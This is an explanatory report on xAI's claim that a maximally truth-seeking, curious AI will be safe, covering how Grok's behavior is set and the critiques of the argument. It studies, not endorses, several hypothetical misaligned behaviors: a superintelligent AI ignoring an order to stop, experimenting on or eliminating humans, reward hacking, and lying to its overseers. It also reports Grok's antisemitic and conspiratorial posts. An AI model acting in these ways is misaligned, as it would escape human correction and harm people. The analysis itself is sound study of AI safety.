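# xAI's claim that a maximally truth-seeking AI will be safe, tested by Grok's behavior

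## xAI, Grok and how a chatbot's behavior is set

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded in March 2023. Its best-known product is Grok, a chatbot that people use in its own app and on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when it was still Twitter. Musk has argued since 2023 that an AI which seeks the truth above all else will be safe for humanity, even once it is far more intelligent than any person, and he presents Grok as the attempt to build one. In May 2025 the same chatbot brought up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions, and two months later it praised Hitler. How much those episodes tell anyone about Musk's argument depends on what in the system produced them, and a chatbot's answer has more than one cause.

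### From OpenAI to SpaceX

Musk co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and at first co-chaired it with Sam Altman. He left the board in 2018, saying that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Musk incorporated xAI on March 9 of that year and, in the same month, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4.

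Musk gave his reasons in April, in a television interview with Tucker Carlson. He complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, which he considered training it to lie. He said he would build a rival called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI" whose purpose would be to work out what the universe is like. The name was later dropped. xAI announced its plans in July 2023, with eleven researchers as co-founders alongside Musk. All eleven had left by the end of March 2026. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a stated public purpose alongside profit, but it had given up that status by May 2024.

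In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. One company then owned Grok, many of the posts it searches and the platform where it publishes its replies. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, at a valuation of $250 billion, and went public that June.

The name changed twice more in 2026, first to SpaceXAI on July 6. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, connected the next change with a September 29 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A user on X asked Musk whether SpaceXAI could make the same change, and Musk agreed. By late October the company's legal terms used the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The company was called xAI throughout 2025, when the best-known incidents happened, and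 this report uses "xAI" for the company under all three names.

### Which Grok?

The word "grok" comes from a Robert Heinlein novel, where it means to understand something deeply. xAI first released the chatbot to a limited group of paying X users in November 2023 and has replaced its underlying model many times since. Grok 3 arrived in February 2025. Grok 4 followed on July 9, 2025, one day after the chatbot's antisemitic posts, according to CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update*. As of early December 2026, the newest language model is Grok 4.7, which xAI released on September 21. The list of releases below SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), the October announcement of a speech model, includes no later language model.

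These recent models are mainly tools for work. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as a product more for programmers than for people who want to chat, though Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) is mostly about coding and office work, with a shorter section on safety and cybersecurity, and does not include the phrase.

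"Grok" can mean at least three things at any one moment, and it is easy to mix them up:

- **The app.** On grok.com or a phone, one person talks with Grok in private. xAI writes the standing instructions, and the model can search while it answers.
- **The programming interface, or API.** A developer's own software sends text to the model and gets text back. For Grok 4.7 the developer pays from $2 per million tokens sent and $6 per million received, a token being a word or a piece of one. The developer, not xAI, writes most of the instructions.
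- **The @grok account.** Anyone on X can tag it under a post, and it replies in public. xAI writes separate instructions for this account. The posts above the question become part of what the model works from, including whatever jokes, insults or false claims they contain.

A researcher who tests Grok through the API may never encounter the instructions that govern @grok. A screenshot of an appalling @grok reply shows the combined effect of the model, those instructions and the surrounding thread. The API and X can also run different versions of the model. SpaceXSI announced Grok 4.5 for the app and for X on July 22, two weeks after its first release, but its list has no such entry for 4.6 or 4.7. In October, someone tagging @grok may therefore well have been getting answers from an older model than a programmer using the API.

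### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks Grok whether Pluto is a planet. The replies below are invented, but the steps are typical for this type of chatbot.

Everything begins with **pretraining**. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every token that could come next. Grok-1, whose weights xAI published in March 2024, has 314 billion of them. During pretraining a program runs through an enormous quantity of text, and at each position it compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty:

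penalty = −log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it)

The penalty is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Training on trillions of tokens this way gives the model a great deal of knowledge, because it is hard to predict text about astronomy without learning some astronomy. But the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. Old encyclopedias call Pluto the ninth planet, while articles written after the International Astronomical Union changed its definition of a planet in 2006 call it a dwarf planet. The model learns to continue both kinds of text. After pretraining alone, it might follow the question about Pluto with an answer or with more quiz questions.

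**Fine-tuning** trains the model to behave like an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026), which describes xAI's work on an earlier release, shows how much of this training now relies on the output of other models. The company first gave the model extra training on engineering data and selected model-generated text. It then had Grok 4.5 produce the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, used other automatic checks to remove the bad ones, and went on to reinforcement learning. Musk also said in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, from OpenAI's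 models.

What the model comes to aim at in this stage is whatever scores well. For Grok 4.5, xAI used hundreds of thousands of tasks, most of them in software engineering, where a computer can often check whether the answer works. That is about as close as training gets to rewarding truth directly. Pluto is harder. No program can run the sentence "Pluto is a planet" and see if it crashes, so a person or another model has to decide which reply deserves the better score, and the judgment of that grader ends up in the weights. (People who labeled and graded data were once xAI's largest division. It laid off 500 of them in September 2025.)

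After fine-tuning, the weights stay fixed until the next round of training. What varies from one conversation to the next is the text that goes in. In symbols, the reply *y* is a draw from

*p*(*y* | *s*, *r*, *x*; *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for the user's question with any conversation before it, *s* for the system prompt and *r* for retrieved text. The word "draw" matters, since there is normally some chance in the choice of each token and the same question can bring two different replies. A single screenshot is thin evidence for that reason alone.

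The **system prompt** is a set of instructions that the operator places in front of every conversation. The user normally does not see it, although xAI now publishes many of Grok's prompts in a public code repository. An employee can change it in minutes, with no retraining at all. Say that it contains this line: "On scientific questions, give the position of the relevant scientific body." Grok answers:

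> No. Astronomers have classed Pluto as a dwarf planet since 2006, because it has not cleared other objects from its orbit.

Now somebody at the company replaces that one line with another: "Do not defer to official bodies; reach your own view." The same model, with every one of its weights unchanged, answers:

> Yes. Pluto is round, it orbits the Sun and it has five moons. A vote by a few hundred astronomers in 2006 did not alter any of that.

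The facts in both replies are correct, yet the answers are opposite. Someone comparing them a day apart could easily believe that xAI had built a new Grok overnight, when only the prompt had changed. But training determines how far one sentence in the prompt moves the answer. A differently trained model might have received the second instruction and still given the astronomers' definition, adding that some people dislike it. Another might have taken "do not defer" as a cue to announce that NASA is hiding something. So even when an odd instruction triggers a terrible answer on a particular day, training is the reason so little was enough to trigger it.

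In **retrieval**, the system runs a search and copies the results into the model's input before the model writes its answer. Musk advertised this feature from Grok's launch, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’*. By the time of Grok 4, outside developers could use it too. Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* describes a search tool that supplies the model with material from X, the web and unnamed news sources. For a question about Pluto, retrieval could bring in a telescope observation more recent than anything in the training data, but it could also bring in a joke. In April 2024, when xAI had Grok writing news summaries for X, users joked about a solar eclipse and Grok produced the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". Grok was repeating the posts in its input, and nobody had trained or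 instructed it to make the claim.

**Filters** come last. They are separate programs or rules that inspect the question or the draft answer and may block or replace it. They leave our Pluto reply unchanged, but they should catch a request for help breaking into a company's network. Such rules can be quite crude. In August 2024 several American state election officials objected to false statements from Grok about ballot deadlines, and xAI had it point people to the government website vote.gov whenever a question used election-related terms. This made Grok less likely to mislead voters but did not improve the model's own information about ballot deadlines. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI announced an "entirely new safeguard stack" and reported that it let through 3.3% of the risky requests on the company's own cybersecurity test. The announcement does not separate the requests that filters stopped from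 those the model refused because of its training.

Outsiders can inspect some of these layers much more easily than others. Anyone can read the published prompts and the posts in a public thread, but xAI keeps the training data, the scoring rules for reinforcement learning and most of the filters secret. So when Grok misbehaves, the public can most easily inspect the prompts, which are also the easiest layer for xAI to change. A claim about future AI chiefly concerns the weights, which are the hardest layer to learn anything about.

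### What it would mean for Grok to be safe

Researchers use the word **alignment** for getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. That last condition is the hardest to meet. If Grok gives a wrong answer about Pluto, people can look it up, complain, and have xAI correct the prompt. If a system reasons better than any human about engineering, politics or its own training, nobody may be able to notice its errors, so it would need to have the right goals already. Musk's claim is about that later system, and Grok is at best evidence from a less capable, present-day one.

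The claim also leans on the word "truth", which covers two different properties of a chatbot, and on "safe", which involves a third.

**Accuracy** is how often a system's statements match the facts. **Honesty** is whether those statements match what the system internally represents as true. A model whose training text stopped in 2005 would state that Pluto is officially the ninth planet, which is inaccurate but honest. Now suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to praise every telescope in stock. The chatbot internally represents one telescope's lens as poor but calls it excellent. If the lens happens to be excellent, the statement is accurate even though the chatbot is dishonest. Fact-checking would not catch this, because it measures only accuracy. To test honesty, a researcher needs separate evidence of what the model represents as true, such as its answer to the same question without pressure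 to answer either way.

**Harmlessness** means that what the system says or does doesn't injure people. A chatbot that gives a stalker his victim's correct home address is accurate and honest, but it may get her killed. Telling a small child that the tooth fairy came last night is inaccurate and dishonest but harms no one.

Musk uses "truth-seeking AI" to mean an AI that aims to believe and say what is true, whether or not it is popular or politically correct. This definition covers accuracy and honesty but not harmlessness, so the claim that such an AI will be safe needs a reason why an AI that wants to know things would also want to leave people unharmed. Musk thinks it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

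## Musk's case that truth-seeking and curiosity make AI safe

Musk has made this case mostly in television interviews, podcasts and live audio chats, and his wording varies from one occasion to the next. He tends to combine three arguments, sometimes in a single answer. They are worth considering separately because a person could easily accept one and reject the other two.

### From TruthGPT to the SpaceX prospectus

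The earliest version of Musk's argument comes from his TruthGPT interview with Tucker Carlson, which Fox aired on April 17, 2023. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, Musk said that building an AI to understand the universe "might be the best path to safety", since such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out people, who are "an interesting part of the universe". According to The Decoder (2023), he compared this to how humans could exterminate chimpanzees but do not. He also accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", Gizmodo reported.

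Three months later, Musk introduced xAI in two live discussions on Twitter. On July 12, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe was "the best thing that I can come up with" for safety (Dezeen, citing Reuters). On July 14, joined by the founding team, he opened by claiming that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, 2023). He made all three arguments in this second discussion, and Readwise has a machine-made transcript of it.

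In 2024 Musk put more emphasis on AI not lying. He said in an interview at the Milken Institute, an American think tank, that AI systems "should not be taught to lie" and should state what they believe even when it is politically incorrect. Teslarati's *Elon Musk talks space, AI and more in Milken Institute interview* noted that he had recently raised the same themes at the Breakthrough Prize awards.

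By November 30, 2025, when the Indian investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath interviewed him, Musk had added beauty to his list of what makes AI safe, alongside truth and curiosity. In The Singju Post's transcript, he explains truth and curiosity at some length but says less about beauty, which he calls "harder to describe, but you know it when you see it".

Musk made his fullest statement of the case in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on it. This time he started from xAI's mission, understanding the universe, and tried to derive everything else from it. He argued that nobody can understand the universe without existing, being curious and having true beliefs, so the mission calls for more intelligence and for truth-seeking. It also calls for preserving humanity, he said, because one open question about the universe is where humanity will go. Patel objected that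 understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three different goals. Musk answered that the first includes the other two.

In late April 2026, Musk testified under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI and presented himself as a defender of AI safety. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that his worries grew sharper whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). That dispute was over Musk's sincerity, which is a separate question from whether he is right about how to make AI safe. On June 1, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, included and defined truth-seeking in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

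In July Musk returned to a shorter version of his argument. He said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that being maximally truth-seeking and curious was "the most important thing for AI safety", and that such an AI would "foster humanity".

### Why a curious AI would keep humanity

Musk usually makes the first argument by comparing planets. He wants people to live on Mars, but Mars, he told Kamath, is "basically a bunch of rocks". In July 2023 he said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together were probably less interesting than humanity. With the unstated steps filled in, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

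1. An AI whose main aim is to understand the universe will value whatever it can learn the most from.
2. It can learn far more from humanity than from the rocks that would be left without humanity.
3. Much of what it could learn about humanity lies in the future, and it can observe that future only if humanity survives.
4. Destroying humanity would gain the AI very little that it could use to learn about anything else.
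5. So an AI with this aim will keep humanity in existence, and will prefer to watch it develop.

Musk supplied step 4 in February 2026, after Patel asked why the AI would not find robots more interesting than people. Musk said that most of what colonizes the galaxy will be robots anyway. If the AI got rid of humanity, he argued, it would gain only a tiny number of robots or solar cells identical to those it already had, and it would lose "the information associated with humanity". The argument now requires only that humans be more interesting than a few extra identical machines, rather than the most interesting thing that anyone could make out of their atoms.

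The arithmetic supports Musk on this point. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect energy all around the sun could leave people the entire planet and lose almost none of that energy.

In 2023 and again in 2026, Musk cited humans' treatment of chimpanzees as a precedent. Humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees, which have no means of defending themselves against us, yet people have set up protected zones for them. Patel then asked whether a protected zone was the best humans could hope for. Musk replied that he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilization. He said the closest picture of a good outcome was in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where people live in great comfort alongside machines far more intelligent than they are.

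### HAL 9000 and the danger of forced lies

Musk illustrates his second argument with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a computer named HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew. Musk attributes the killings to two orders HAL had received, to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, and to keep them from knowing about it. Astronauts who reached the monolith alive would find out about it, so HAL concluded, in Musk's telling, that it had to bring them there dead. The film leaves HAL's motives more open than that. The lesson Musk has drawn from it, in nearly the same words since 2023, is "don't force the AI to lie".

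He describes two slightly different faults under this heading. In July 2023 he objected to training an AI "to not say what it actually thinks is true", which is a failure of honesty. Talking to Kamath in 2025, he worried about forcing an AI to *believe* falsehoods, which makes it inaccurate but not dishonest. For that case he paraphrased Voltaire: "those who believe in absurdities can commit atrocities." Both faults fit into one argument:

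1. A capable AI reasons from what it has learned to accept, and it acts on its conclusions.
2. If developers train it to assert or believe falsehoods, some of what it accepts will conflict with the evidence or with the rest of what it accepts.
3. A capable reasoner with conflicting premises or orders can arrive at almost any conclusion, including the conclusion that it should harm people.
4. Training an AI to be politically correct means training it to assert or believe falsehoods.
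5. So that kind of training is dangerous, and developers should let an AI say what it believes while keeping its beliefs as close to reality as they can.

Step 3 resembles the result in logic that any statement follows from a contradiction. If a system accepts both a statement P and its negation, not-P, it can infer "P or Q" from P, for any Q, because an "or" statement is true if at least one half is true. Not-P then rules out the first half, which leaves Q, and Q can be "the astronauts must die". The resemblance is loose because a language model does not work through formal proofs, but Musk talks in these terms. He told Patel that a developer who makes an AI say things it does not believe, or gives it "axioms that are incompatible", can make it "go insane and do terrible things".

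The fourth step in Musk's argument is his complaint about his competitors. He criticized OpenAI by name in April 2023, and that July he said that optimizing an AI for political correctness was "incredibly dangerous". His later complaints about particular answers from Grok relate to his influence on the chatbot rather than to this step.

Musk blames training data as well as fine-tuning. He said in the Readwise transcript that a model that learns to predict internet text will give answers that are "popular but wrong". Nearly everyone once thought, for example, that the sun revolved around the Earth. He told Kamath that a model trained on the internet absorbs propaganda and then has trouble reasoning, because the lies do not fit with reality. If he is right, a company with no political agenda could still produce a dangerous AI by letting it repeat what it has read, so somebody has to work at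 making it truthful.

### Whose morality?

Musk's third argument is against simply teaching an AI right from wrong. "If you try to program morality, you have to ask whose morality", he said in July 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) before rejecting the plan. Musk argued that even a developer who programmed morality very well would face what he called the inversion problem, or Waluigi.

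Luigi is the hero's brother in Nintendo's Mario games, and Waluigi is his nasty opposite. (The machine transcript of the xAI launch turns Luigi into "Ouija", which makes the passage hard to follow.) The "Waluigi effect" is a half-joking name for the idea that training a model to be good also teaches it how to be bad. Alexander explained it with vectors. Say that training gives a model these strengths for three traits:

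*v* = (honest 0.9, kind 0.8, patient 0.7)

The opposite character is

−*v* = (honest −0.9, kind −0.8, patient −0.7)

The hard part for a model is learning which traits matter and by how much. After that, reversing the sign is enough to produce a villain. A model that knows exactly what kindness requires can do the opposite every time, rather than only by accident. The fear is that a small disturbance, such as an odd prompt or a bit of further training, might flip the sign.

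Musk thinks that facts about the physical world are immune to this, since "you actually can't invert it". His argument then runs:

1. People disagree about morality, so whoever programs a morality into an AI has to choose whose.
2. A model that has learned a moral ideal has in effect learned its opposite too, and a small change may switch it from one to the other.
3. Physical truth belongs to no faction and has no workable opposite.
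4. So developers should aim an AI at the truth, and not at a morality of their own choosing.

Musk has not explained why the lack of an opposite would protect anyone, but one possible reason is that an AI with inverted beliefs about physics would be incompetent. It would expect its fuel not to burn, so its rockets would fail, and so would any plan it made against people. An AI with inverted morals could still be an excellent rocket engineer, which would make it both hostile and competent.

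In July 2023, Musk proposed that an AI handle subjective questions, which physics cannot settle, by giving answers conditional on what the user believes. Asked whether eating meat is wrong, it might explain what follows if animal suffering counts as much as human suffering, and what follows if it counts for much less, so nobody at xAI would have to decide which view is right. Musk has also applied the inversion worry to his company's name. He joked to Patel that OpenAI had turned out closed and Anthropic misanthropic, and said he had intentionally picked "xAI" as a name that "you can't invert, really".

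### A mission, a training target or a line in the prompt

When Musk calls Grok truth-seeking, he could be referring to xAI's purpose, the behavior Grok's training rewards, or the instructions Grok is given. He moves freely between these meanings. For example, he applied the company's mission to the model when he told Patel that things would turn out very well to the extent that Grok "adheres to that mission statement".

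As a company mission, truth-seeking is a promise by people about what they will try to build. SpaceX worded it most carefully in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June prospectus, where it defined truth-seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence, logic, data and reasoning from first principles. SpaceX said that Grok is designed for this, and that access to posts on X helps by supplying current information and a range of viewpoints. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in a prospectus, so SpaceX is more bound by this wording than it would be by a podcast remark. It gave a scientific reason for the mission, saying it believes that understanding the universe requires a truth-seeking approach to AI.

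As a **training target**, truth-seeking has to become a score. Musk said in July 2023 that an AI should minimize the gap between what it thinks is true and what is true, while admitting that it would never close the gap entirely. He gave no formula, but a common one is

error = (*p* − *t*)²

where *p* is the probability the model gives to a statement, and *t* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Take his own example and suppose that 99% of the relevant training text says the sun goes around the Earth. A model that only has to predict the text does best by giving that claim a probability of 0.99. Its error by the formula is then 0.99², or about 0.98, which is almost as bad as an error can get.

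The difficulty is finding out *t*. In the same discussion, a member of xAI's founding team said they would begin with mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and then try to expand into "fuzzier areas". By 2026 Musk was relying on experiment. "Reality is the best verifier", he told Patel: if the AI makes an error in a rocket design, the rocket blows up, however persuasive the AI is. He expects future reinforcement learning to consist largely of tests like this.

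Truth-seeking can be an instruction in a system prompt, such as "You are maximally truth-seeking", which an operator can add or delete without retraining the model.

Musk's first argument concerns what an AI is trained to aim for. He predicts how an AI will behave once it is far more intelligent than humans, and his prediction requires the AI to acquire a stable aim of its own in training and keep it. His argument about forced lies also applies to prompts, because an operator can order a model to conceal something, as HAL's superiors did.

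### What Musk concedes

Musk hedges this claim a lot. In 2023 he said truth-seeking "might" be the best path and was the best thing he could come up with. In February 2026, after nearly three years of running xAI, he still called understanding the universe only "the best thing I can think of" as a goal likely to turn out well for humanity. "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties", he told Patel, adding that he was not saying the AI would necessarily adhere to its mission. He argued that trying was better than not trying.

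He also accepts that he needs tools he does not have yet. Patel asked how xAI would deal with reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and pointed out that an AI could be right about physics while lying to the people in charge of it. Musk answered that xAI is working on "debuggers", methods for looking inside a model and tracing a mistake or an attempt at deception back to the stage of training that caused it. He credited Anthropic, a rival, with good work on this. He wants outside checks too, and in 2023 he called for a regulator to act as referee. In July 2026 he proposed that competing companies get a week or two to test each new frontier model before its release.

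In 2023 Musk opposed programming morality into AI, but his position has since moved. In 2026 he told Patel that he would certainly emphasize to Grok that humanity is its "daddy" and that it should not forget to expand human consciousness. He told The Economist that developers should make sure an AI has "good values" and "cares about humanity". This is far from a detailed moral code, but it means he no longer relies entirely on the AI's curiosity for human survival. Adding a direct instruction to care about people is probably more robust, since it gives the AI a second reason to preserve humanity.

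Musk's attitude to the risk has also changed. In July 2023 he said he would pause advanced AI if he could. Two years later, around the launch of Grok 4, he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity and wanted to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025). In July 2026, The Economist's interviewer reminded him that he had recently put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. He replied that the risk was "not zero" but gave no new number. He said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone.

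Musk's largest concession is that people may be unable to control advanced AI. He told Patel it would be foolish to assume that people could control machines with a million times their combined intelligence, and he told The Economist it would be vanity to think that he could do it himself. In August 2026 he told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that this was why SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), who relays the remark from a report by The Information in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, saw no sense in it, asking why it matters who builds AI first if nobody can control it. Musk's other statements suggest an answer. If people cannot overrule such an AI once it exists, everything depends on the aims it starts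 with, and he believes that his are safer than his competitors'.

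## Whether the argument holds in theory

Of Musk's three arguments, only the one about curiosity gives an AI a reason to keep people alive. His argument about forced lies describes one way an AI could go wrong, and his argument about morality is a reason to avoid the obvious alternative. If curiosity doesn't protect people, neither of the other two arguments shows that anything else would.

### What a curious AI would do with people

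Scott Alexander replied to Musk on Astral Codex Ten within days of xAI's launch in July 2023. He felt "deep affection" for the plan and shared Musk's unease about building one group's morality into AI. But he thought that nobody knew how to build a maximally curious AI, and that building one would be a disaster. He argued that an AI could be curious about humans and still harm them, just as many scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm the ones they study.

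An AI could be interested in people without wishing them well. Alexander wrote that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because control groups are good science. In the Tuskegee study, American government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades to see how the disease would progress, and many of the men died of it. A separate concern for the people they study stops most researchers from doing such things, and Musk's original argument left that concern out.

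An AI could also lose interest in humans, and after a thousand years of watching them it might prefer to watch intelligent lizard-people. Alexander noted that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats, but once they had seen what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Musk's later point that an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth partly answers the objection about lizards. The galaxy is large, so the AI could put them somewhere else. But it would still give up some energy, because the Earth's tiny share of sunlight is thousands of times the power that humanity uses. If the AI has nothing more to learn from people, even a very small use for that energy is worth more to it than they are.

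Alexander's third worry was that the AI might not need living people at all. It could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and run simulations, perhaps crude ones like the game *SimCity*, whose citizens are little more than a set of traffic preferences. Musk could fairly respond that a simulation contains only what its builder already knows, so an AI would need real people to check it against. I think that is right, but the AI would need only a sample of people, and they wouldn't have to be free or comfortable.

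All of this assumes that developers can at least give an AI the kind of curiosity they have in mind. Alexander doubted it. Reinforcement learning rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior during training. He imagined an AI that passes every test of curiosity, finding lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned any of these goals:

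- **To know where every atom in the solar system is.** An empty solar system is the easiest one to know completely, so a powerful enough AI might empty it.
- **To understand the things that exist now.** Children who have not been born yet would only complicate matters, and the AI might forbid people to have any.
- **To study whatever is most complex.** By some mathematical definitions random noise is more complex than a human being, so the AI might replace humans with noise.

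Alexander's last point was that an order is easier to reverse than a built-in goal. If Musk builds an AI that follows orders and then orders it to be curious, he can tell it to stop when it starts cutting people open. An AI whose own basic goal is curiosity would treat the order to stop as just one more fact about humans. Alexander therefore wanted developers to get AIs to follow orders first and leave arguments about grand goals for later.

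xAI's products have in fact gone mostly in the direction he recommended. The company trains Grok to do what users ask, and sells it for coding and office work. That probably makes Grok safer than the AI in Musk's argument, but it also makes Grok a poor specimen of it.

### A coin, a society and a noisy television

Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity would give their highest score to something people find very boring, and simple arithmetic supports him.

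Suppose first that curiosity means seeking surprise. The usual measure of surprise at an event is −log₂ *p*, in bits, where *p* is the probability the AI gave to the event beforehand. For a yes-or-no question to which the AI correctly gives the probability *p*, the average surprise is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin has *p* = 0.5, so *H* is 1 bit. Every toss yields that much information, because no amount of study makes the next toss easier to predict.

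Now suppose the AI knows a human society well enough to predict, with 99% confidence, the answer to one yes-or-no question about each person every day, such as whether she will take the bus to work. Each answer supplies *H*(0.99), or about 0.081 bits, so one fair coin toss supplies as much information as about twelve people's answers. All eight billion people together supply about 650 million bits a day. A device that tosses a billion electronic coins a second would supply more than that in its first second.

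The obvious fix is to reward **learning progress**, meaning the fall in the AI's surprise as it improves. The coin then gives no reward, since the AI's surprise is 1 bit both before and after studying it. Studying society gives much more reward at first. While the AI can only guess, each question carries 1 bit of surprise. When it can predict people with 90% confidence, that falls to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531. Going from 90% to 99% gains another 0.388. But if the last 1% is pure chance, the gains stop there. However long the AI watches, its total gain can't exceed the 1 bit of surprise it started with.

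Musk's own suggestion in 2023 was that an AI should minimize the gap between what it believes and what is true. If the AI can only learn, that is harmless. If it can also act, it can shrink the gap by making the world easier to predict. Here is how three objects compare once the AI has learned all it can about them, with (*p* − *t*)² again as the error:

| | Surprise (higher is better) | Learning progress (higher is better) | Average error (lower is better) |
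|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0.25 |
| Well-known society | 0.081 bits | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Bare rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The society is not best in any column. The coin is best in the first, the rock is best in the last, and everything is equally worthless in between.

The numbers are made up, and the example is unfair to Musk in one respect, because real societies keep changing. People write new songs and start new religions, and an AI that valued learning progress could go on learning from them for as long as they did. This seems to me the best version of his argument, and it fits his remark that where humanity will go is an open question about the universe. But if people changed too slowly, such an AI could cause a change itself, for example by starting a war, and learn from that.

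Reinforcement learning researchers have dealt with a small version of this problem for decades. They often give an agent (a program that chooses actions) an extra reward for curiosity so that it explores. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. Such an agent can get stuck on random events. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent that watches leaves moving in a breeze and stays curious about them forever because it can never predict every pixel.

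The trap is known as the **noisy TV problem**. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting the agents switch it to a random channel. The agents learned to solve the maze much more slowly, although some still succeeded after a very long run.

Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward learning progress, meaning the reduction in prediction error over time. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares this with rewarding prediction error itself, on a grid of 900 squares that each show 200 pixels. Half the squares are predictable. In the other half, a coin toss sets every pixel on each visit, and no predictor can get its average error much below 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for prediction error still had an error of 7.11 on the predictable squares, so it had learned almost nothing. The agent rewarded for improvement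 reduced its error on those squares to 2.94.

So better definitions help, but an agent can still get trapped in other ways. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a method that keeps an agent from getting stuck in front of a television that flips between a few fixed pictures. The agent could still get stuck in front of one that always shows new pictures, which a superintelligent AI could build for itself.

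### Would an AI that never lied be safe?

Musk's argument about forced lies has some support from researchers who disagree with his solution. People often keep controversial opinions to themselves to avoid trouble. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggested that training an AI not to say objectionable things puts it under similar pressure and may well teach it to deceive.

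The step from contradiction to murder is weaker. In formal logic anything follows from a contradiction, but a system that reasons with probabilities doesn't work like that. If one thermometer reads 10 degrees and another reads 20, a sensible reasoner becomes less sure of the temperature, but the conflict gives it no reason to kill the astronauts. Whether training on falsehoods makes real language models dangerous is an empirical question, and researchers have since run experiments on it.

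Musk's premise that political correctness means falsehood also conflates three behaviors. A company can train a chatbot to deny a true statement, decline to discuss it or put it politely, and only the denial is a lie. HAL could have avoided lying by telling the astronauts that part of their mission was secret.

Even if Musk is right that forcing an AI to lie can make it dangerous, it does not follow that an AI that is not forced to lie is safe. True beliefs would help an AI that already has bad aims to achieve them, just as an accurate floor plan helps a burglar.

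### Inverted morals and inverted truth

Alexander was skeptical of the Waluigi effect too. He pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi, and that it had simply become anti-Nazi. When he asked it to say good things about a series of historical figures and then about Hitler, it refused to praise Hitler, and he had never seen it turn pro-Nazi. But this was an informal test of a 2023 chatbot. In later experiments, narrow training on bad examples made models behave badly in general, which gives the worry more substance.

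His other objection doesn't depend on the evidence. If training an AI toward a goal also teaches it the opposite, then training it to be curious should produce an incurious version, or "Waluigi", that prefers moon dust to people and sterilizes the Earth to get more of it.

Musk's answer is that nobody can invert physics. That constrains an AI's beliefs but not its statements. An AI could understand physics perfectly, be 99% sure that a bridge will collapse, and report a probability of 1% by subtracting its real estimate from 100%. To lie this way consistently, it would need to know the truth just as much as an honest AI would.

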